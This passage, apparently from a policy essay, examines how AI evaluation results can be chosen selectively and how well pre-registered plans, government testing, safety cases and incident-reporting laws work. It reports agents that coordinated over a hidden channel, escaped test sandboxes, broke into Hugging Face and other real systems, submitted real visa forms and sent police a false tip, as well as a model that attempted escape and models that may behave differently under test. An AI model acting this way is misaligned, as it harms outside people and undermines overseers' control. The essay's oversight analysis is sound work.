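| B | None | Best of 10 | 47% |
| C | Detailed instructions | 1 | 44% |
| D | Detailed instructions and software tools | 1 | 51% |
| E | Detailed instructions and software tools | Best of 10 | 62% |

The lab and a worried tester could summarize the same results differently, both using correct numbers. The lab could publish, "In conditions close to ordinary use, the model solved 38% of the problems, well below our limit. The average across all five runs was 48%." The tester could write, "With tools, the model passed the limit on its first attempt. The score rose whenever we gave it more help, so it could rise further."

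The lab is thinking of a beginner who asks once and gives up, while the tester is thinking of a patient user who knows how to use the tools. The framework can't settle their disagreement because it sets the limit at 50% without defining which kind of run counts.

How many attempts an evaluation should count depends on the danger. A hacker usually knows at once when an attack has worked, so one success in ten tries is still a success. A beginner with ten answers to a biology question may not know which one is right, so scoring only the best of the ten may overstate the risk.

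Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Suppose the model refused to answer 30 of the 200 problems in run A. It solved 76 of the other 170, or 45%, and a user who got around the refusals might see a success rate closer to that. A lab that tests only the version with safeguards learns less about what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

Even a clear pass mark is hard to apply to scores close to it. On a test of 200 problems, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a model that scores 47% could have a true score above 50%. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so an honest lab can report a wrong result.

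### What each kind of evidence can settle

A regulator could look at a system card, ask for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), read the raw transcripts, require the lab to file its plan before testing, or have a government body repeat the test.

| | System card | Safety case | Raw transcripts | Plan filed in advance | Government repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
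| Who selects the evidence? | The lab | The lab | The official, if the lab must hand over every run | The lab, but before it knows the results | The government, within the access it gets |
| Did it exist before the request? | No | The records behind it did | Yes | Yes, if the law requires a plan for every test | No, but the lab doesn't write it |
| Can someone check it independently? | Rarely | Only with the records behind it | Yes, by rerunning the saved version | Yes, against the results and logs | Yes, if a second team gets the same access |
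| Does lying cost more than bad news? | Depends on the fine | Depends on the fine | More often, because faking records can be a crime | Depends on the penalty for a missing result | The lab has less chance to lie, but could supply the wrong version |
| Can the lab predict the check? | Yes | Yes | Not if the official picks what to read | Yes | Only partly, if the questions stay secret |

Transcripts are the best way to find out what happened in a past test. They show whether the model failed the task or refused it, whether a tool crashed partway through, and whether the grader marked a correct answer wrong. An official who saw only the score would not learn about the 30 refusals in run A.

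The five runs would produce 4,600 transcripts, which is too many for one person to read carefully. An official could start with all the refusals and crashes, then read a random sample of the rest. Some transcripts would contain dangerous biological information, so officials should read them at the lab. Transcripts also can't show what the model would have done with better tools, because nobody tested it with them.

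### Filing the plan before the test

Drug companies register most trials before they know the results, and AI labs could do the same with evaluations. It might work like this:

1. Before testing, the lab sends the regulator a digital fingerprint of the model and a plan. The plan names the problems, instructions, tools, number of attempts, scoring rule and pass mark. It also commits the lab to a particular response if the model reaches the mark.
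2. The regulator records the date and keeps the plan confidential, so that nobody can train a model on the problems.
3. The lab runs the test and reports every result, including runs it abandoned.
4. If the lab changed anything along the way, it marks the change and explains it.

Under this system, the invented lab would have to say in advance whether run A or run E counts against its 50% limit. It could still choose run A, but it would have to defend that choice without knowing that run A gives the lowest score.

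The easiest way around the rule is for the lab to run all five versions in secret, see that run A gives 38%, and then file a plan for run A. Some Indian drug technicians did much the same with hidden trial tests. Matching chip time to a log wouldn't help much, because the whole virus test needs only 4,600 answers, which would be easy to hide among the millions a popular model gives every day. An employee might be the only person who could expose the secret runs.

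A lab could also write a plan so loosely that almost any test would fit it, for instance by promising to use "appropriate tools". It could file ten plans and report on three, unless the regulator demanded a result or an explanation for each one. Or it could test as promised, then train the model further and release a different version. The regulator could detect this from the fingerprint, but would need a rule on how much a model can change before the lab has to test it again.

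Too strict a plan would do harm, because good testers think of better tools as they work and should be free to use them. The plan should therefore set a minimum amount of effort, and the lab should report any extra work separately.

### What government testers found in 2026

A government can avoid relying on the lab's choices by running its own tests. In the United States, this is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers can decide whether to give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, which let it measure capabilities that the safeguards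 would otherwise block.

Models without safeguards are also more dangerous to test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and that their safeguards had been reduced so that staff could test them fully. A government laboratory that accepts such models needs a test environment at least as secure as the one that failed.

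Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and considered too powerful for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, The Last Ones, the model had to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

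A company could truthfully say that the model failed 70% of the time. But if its real success rate is 30%, an attacker who made five attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

About five weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their results would differ by three or more in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The success on the second simulation is better evidence that the newer version was more capable. Either way, an official who had only the April result would have underestimated the model that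 Anthropic had in May.

AISI's results also depended on its budget. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relays the observation that Mythos did better the more computing AISI paid for. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model would have appeared safer if the tester had stopped sooner. Government testers should therefore report how much they spent and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

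Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that AISI acknowledged it couldn't determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. A regulator can therefore learn from the result that the model can take over a weakly defended network, but not what it could do to a well-protected bank.

Test results are also going out of date faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though it is unclear whether that was a one-time jump.

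### A voluntary review with secret rules

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a federal review of models before release. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which get it early to improve their defences.

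Companies and officials had argued over the length of that period. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but leaves little time to design a new one if the model does something unexpected. The 30 days come before release to outsiders, so a lab's own employees may already have used the model for months when the review starts. The invented lab's virus test would also fall outside the review, because the order's tests cover only hacking.

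The order rules out using this review to create a mandatory licence, so a company that refuses access breaks no law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up extensive official processes, including the classified tests. Shortly before officials finished the details, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed as an open question whether it was truly voluntary. As with the September accord, a large lab may find it hard to refuse in practice. But officials can't force the lab to hand over a particular version of a model or remove the safeguards, whereas a regulator with legal powers could.

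It is hard to be more definite because the rules are secret. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to produce key documents.

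It is a good idea to keep test questions secret so that labs can't prepare their models for them. Secret rules for testing are much harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell whether testers tried hard enough or treated every lab the same. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the rules, while developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, so a smaller developer may not know what it would be agreeing to.

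The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models and that federal agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. They might hesitate to tell the NSA that its tests are poor, because the government funds them, but even a cautious second opinion would be better than none.

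### Should a model need approval before release?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the FDA's system for new drugs as "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires testing and then uses the data to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company will test more under this system if the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. The company also has a reason to behave well, because it will need approval for its next product.

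Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether the approach is best for drugs, but they doubt that it would suit AI without major changes. They see four areas of poor fit:

- **The product.** A drug is a particular molecule. A model changes with each update, and the tools around it can change what it does.
- **Unknown harms.** Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can estimate how likely it is. For AI, nobody has a full list of what could go wrong, let alone the probabilities.
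- **Harm that spreads.** Most drugs endanger mainly the people who take them, but an AI system's failures may spread to people who never used it.
- **Many hands.** One company usually answers for a drug. Different companies may train a model, adapt it and build it into a product.

Officials can also usually see that a drug trial is taking place, because it needs hospitals and patients. But an AI lab can test or use a model without anyone outside noticing.

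*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic and bases its proposal mainly on aircraft certification. A lab would need permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the lab would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the lab would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would get a document setting out how the lab could release it and what safeguards the lab must keep.

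This answers some of the objections. The regulated products would be all models above the threshold, and there would be few of them because they cost so much to train. As in Wills's plan, officials would know about a model from the start. They would also have a say in the test plan, whereas a regulator that only receives a plan might have to accept a bad one.

It does much less about unknown harms. *Certified Safe* itself lists major challenges that include writing requirements that cover everything important and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. It also acknowledges that a lab might use a model internally without permission. One of its urgent recommendations is to improve evaluation techniques, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest. OpenAI now also wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do, which would depend on the same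 techniques.

Aircraft certification can go wrong as well. *Certified Safe* praises its record in American commercial aviation, but two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. American officials had certified the aircraft, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived them about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. A power to refuse approval makes companies produce evidence, but it also makes unfavorable evidence very expensive for them. AI regulators would still need transcripts and repeat tests to check the evidence they received.

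### Who can argue with a safety case?

*Certified Safe* would have the regulator write the requirements, whereas in a safety case the developer makes its own argument that the system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the idea that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. The invented lab might argue that its model can't help a beginner grow a virus, that filters would block most requests anyway, and that staff would notice anyone who got past the filters. Each claim needs evidence, so a critic can see that the first claim depends on run A and ask about run E.

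OpenAI announced its AI training safety guidelines on September 28, 2026, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for the outputs staff want. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the process. Before a run starts or continues, staff must explain how they will shape the model's behaviour, contain it and monitor it. Someone else then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI also wants staff to keep transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.

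This is a better process than a single memo with a list of signatures. The dissent report is especially useful because it gives officials a specific document to ask for, with the training team's reply attached. But everyone with a guaranteed say works for OpenAI and has a boss there. The guidelines say auditors should get enough access to check the argument, but mention no power for them or a regulator to stop a run. Auditors can also get less access than they expected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo Research complained in December that OpenAI had limited Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation.

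Employees may also be reluctant to write a harsh dissent. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) is a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies from three safety employees the company had just dismissed, including Wang, who had helped to lead the safety cases programme. The letter warns that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. It gives one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals. But a process that relies on colleagues to criticise each other works badly if they think they could be fired for it, whether or not that fear is justified.

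A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring a second dissent report from someone the lab doesn't employ who has access to the same transcripts. The lab could still make the decision, but it would have to answer the outsider's objections in writing before continuing the run.

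## Which tools could bring out incidents promptly and in full?

Even a well-argued safety case can leave out problems that arise once a run starts. Officials then depend on the lab to notice the problem, understand it and report it. In 2026, the labs usually reported incidents quickly once they understood them, but they sometimes took months to notice them.

### Three incidents and when the labs noticed

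Most of these dates come from the labs' own reports.

| | OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic models in outside organisations' systems | Anthropic model's visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 11–13 | One case in January, three more from April onward | One in May, 19 in August |
| When the lab noticed | Warning signs from late May, the break-in itself on July 20 | July 24 for three cases, August for the fourth | Late September |
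| When it told those affected | July 20 | July 27 for the first three cases | October 8 |
| When it told the authorities | No date in its first public statement | No date in its July report | State Department on October 8, White House by October 9 |
| When it told the public | July 21 | July 30, and September 9 for the fourth case | October 9 |
| What prompted disclosure | A security alert and Hugging Face's own announcement | OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic's discovery of the applications |

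OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem three times before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal system. The responders fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the agents' message board.

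Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had got into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not work out that the intruder was probably its own agents until July 20, after another alert.

OpenAI's August technical report includes the three early warnings, although critics cited by Huxiu said it left them out. According to the report, OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff responded to them. OpenAI had asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three warnings came before that period, so the reviewers couldn't establish how staff had responded.

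OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23. By the next day, staff had found three cases in which models had entered real organisations' systems during tests that staff believed had no internet connection. In the worst case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so the intrusions might never have come to light without the search.

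The visa applications came from a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the 20 applications. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions sensitive forms on real websites but doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request.

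In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay.

In a fifth case, a government tester, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, so government testers can also cause incidents.

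### Would California's law cover them?

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* summarises the first three, and the fourth is in the statute.

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
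2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply to a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

None of the companies' reports describes a death or injury, which rules out the first and third categories. The harm also appears to have been far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the second probably doesn't apply either, and deception is the only category left.

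The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI's agents communicated through a channel that staff had not approved and gave themselves administrator powers. California could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. OpenAI could answer that the agents broke the rules without deceiving anyone, or that the test was designed to bring out hacking. The second answer is weaker, because OpenAI wanted to see attacks on practice targets, not on its own network. OpenAI also publicly called the incident a "warning shot", so it would struggle to deny that the risk had grown.

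Anthropic probably didn't have to report its models' break-ins. The law covers deception only when a model deceives its developer. Anthropic's staff had told the models they had no internet access, and nothing in its account suggests that the models deceived the company. The visa applications probably fall outside the law too. The false murder tip was deceptive, but it deceived the police rather than the developer.

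The 24-hour limit applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It might have applied if an agent had taken over a hospital's computers, but it seems unlikely to cover any of these cases.

For other critical safety incidents, the developer has 15 days to report after "discovering" the incident. If the Hugging Face break-in counted and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report was due by August 4. If the June 27 alert was the discovery, the deadline would have been July 12, in the middle of the break-in. But in June, staff knew only that agents were misusing an internal system. The law's reporting section doesn't specify how much a developer must understand before it has discovered an incident.

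### What California receives

A report to California can be very short. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the state's form calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

Labs often learn more about an incident after they first report it. OpenAI (2026) initially named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later, it added that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. In September, the public learned that an OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government website. That happened in June, according to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026), and Australia now plans to require developers to notify its government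 rapidly of significant incidents.

An early report of an incident will often be incomplete, but a lab that waits for the full story will report too late. The law could require labs to report the basic facts within a day or two, then send updates, and give a full account of the cause, with the relevant logs, by a later deadline.

The public can't look up whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed an incident report with California, because the state's public records law exempts such reports. OpenAI's first statement and Anthropic's July report don't mention filing one, though either company may have done so. The state's first annual summary won't name companies, so it won't settle the question either.

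Members of the public can also report incidents to California. Hugging Face could have done so on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. However, the state can choose whether to review these reports, whereas it must review those from developers.

### The federal order and the guidance

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the visa applications on October 9 by telling all AI companies that disclosing incidents immediately and repairing any harm were "not optional". But Curi and colleagues point out that the task force didn't explain in its statement how the government would enforce this or what penalties it would impose.

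The order's legal force is doubtful. The full statement cites no statute, only the task force's mission and the government's voluntary agreement with the labs. A federal body generally needs authority from Congress to punish a company for withholding information. A lab that ignored the order might therefore break no law, though it could annoy the FTC, whose chair helps lead the task force.

Labs would also struggle to know what to report, because the statement doesn't define an incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the order as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15. The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting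 system. Its 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published more precise guidance. According to Hoefer, it defines a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the lab, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. Labs can also share near misses with the agencies, meaning events that came close to being control incidents.

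The guidance also advises labs to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, work out what the agents did and why, and strengthen their controls before restarting. An official would learn far more from all of this than from California's short form.

But the guidance is voluntary, and its definition of a control incident doesn't fit every serious case. OpenAI's agents plainly caused a control incident, and the visa applications probably count too. The Anthropic break-ins are less clear, because staff had told the models to attack and the open internet connection was a human mistake. A strict reading could therefore include the 20 incomplete visa forms but exclude the theft of a company's passwords during the break-ins.

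SB 53 offers an unusual way to make federal guidance binding. California can accept the guidance as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if it is at least as strict and aims to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chose the federal guidance and then failed to follow it would violate SB 53. But few developers would have a reason to choose it if that meant reporting more incidents.

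### Would leniency bring out more reports?

In mid-November, the task force reportedly urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents over the next 12 months. The source is *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent that relies on an unnamed official and gives inconsistent dates for the meeting. If the post is accurate, the task force went from demanding reports in October to encouraging voluntary ones a month later, perhaps because it doubted it could enforce its demand.

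Officials had good reason to try leniency. A candid report shows investigators what failed and when staff knew, and Hoefer notes that this information would be as useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as to safety experts.

Kaplow and Shavell's theory of self-reporting suggests that federal leniency may not be enough to get labs to report incidents. Suppose a lab finds that one of its agents broke into a company that never noticed. If the break-in came out, the lab would owe $60 million to federal regulators and $40 million in state penalties and private lawsuits. With a 10% chance of detection, staying silent would cost $10 million on average. Even if federal regulators waived their whole share, reporting would cost $40 million. A lab that cared only about money would stay silent unless the chance of detection was above 40%.

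The task force can't waive the other $40 million. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in the same month as the leniency proposal, and the EU can impose its own fines. Congress could do more, for instance by barring private plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but letting them prove the facts in other ways.

Regulators should also limit leniency to accidents, so that labs don't become careless. They could withdraw it if managers ignored a serious warning or the lab's report left out something important.

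American aviation has used a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If the aviation regulator later learns of an unintentional violation from another source, it generally won't fine or suspend a pilot who filed a report within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. AI labs would be harder to keep anonymous, because there are so few that an expert could often guess which one had filed a report.

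Leniency may not have mattered much in this year's incidents. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins before the leniency proposal existed, even though the victims it contacted hadn't noticed them. Hugging Face had already discovered its intruder and was investigating, so OpenAI would have had little chance of keeping its role secret. Leniency would matter most when a lab is less scrupulous and its victim hasn't noticed the break-in.

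### What should trigger a report?

The law could require a report when a model causes harm, when a lab loses control of it, or when it breaks the limits of a test.

| | Death or injury | Loss of control, even without harm | Any breach of a test's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No | Yes, probably from late May | Yes |
| Anthropic models' break-ins | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Probably | Yes |
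| Agent tries to leave a sealed test and fails | No | No, but possibly a near miss | Yes |
| Number of reports | Very few | Somewhere in between | Tens of thousands |

A rule requiring labs to report deaths and injuries would be simple, and drug makers already report serious side effects under a similar one. But it would have missed all of this year's main incidents. A broader definition of harm would cover the break-ins, but only after they had harmed an outsider. Because the technology could cause a catastrophe, officials also need to hear about near misses.

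Requiring labs to report every breach would flood regulators with reports. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Most had caused no known harm outside the labs, and some came from tests where staff were trying to make the model misbehave. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, but staff had designed the tasks to be unsolvable without escaping.

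If each report took an hour, about 17 people could read 30,000 in a year, but they would spend most of their time on failed attempts to escape artificial tests and might handle the one serious report as routinely as the rest. Banks' suspicious activity reports have caused a similar problem on a much larger scale.

Loss of control is probably the best trigger for a mandatory report, if the law defines it by facts that staff can check. A rule that covered "serious" incidents wouldn't have worked on June 27, because OpenAI's on-call staff didn't think the problem was serious enough to stop the test. The law could instead require a report whenever an agent reaches a real system outside its test or gives itself access that nobody granted. That would also cover the Anthropic break-ins, regardless of who left the connection open.

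Under this rule, with a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' internet access by about June 10, a month before they broke into Hugging Face. Even if officials had done nothing with the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write up what the internal team had seen, and the leaders who handled the July 5 response might then have known about the message board.

Labs could report the remaining breaches as monthly totals, sorted by type, and let officials pick a random sample to read in full. A sudden rise in escape attempts would show up in the totals even if each attempt had failed. Officials could use the sample to check whether staff were labelling serious events as minor.

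### A duty to search the logs

SB 53's reporting period starts when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab that never checks its records can stay silent for years without missing a deadline. Shortening the period wouldn't help, because it would still start at discovery. OpenAI went public a day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic went public six days after finding its first three cases, but Anthropic's earliest known case had gone unnoticed since January.

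A reporting deadline that starts when a lab discovers an incident also discourages the lab from looking for incidents, much as a duty to report test results can discourage it from running tests. A law could counter this by requiring regular searches and by counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful lab would have found the incident.

Even a willing lab can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Staff found the missing set, which included the January case, in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. This turned up the four known cases and no others as serious. A lab should therefore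 list all of its record-keeping systems in its search report and identify which ones staff searched.

Officials also need to know what share of incidents the search catches. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a search that catches only 70% of such incidents would do that about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew what those cases looked like when it designed the scan. A regulator could run a harder test by planting 50 fake incidents in a copy of the logs, without telling the search team what they were, and counting how many the team found.

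Members of Congress have asked about incidents too, but they can't easily make a company answer a letter. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a September 2 letter complaining that Anthropic had not said how many times its internally used models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year. With regular searches, a regulator could at least ask for the latest count and the records behind it.

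One lab's incident should also prompt searches at the others. Anthropic started its own search two days after OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI had only sent California a confidential report on August 4, Anthropic might have kept running the same tests with the internet connection open. A regulator that receives a confidential report could promptly send every lab a description of the failure, without naming the company, and require each lab to search for it.
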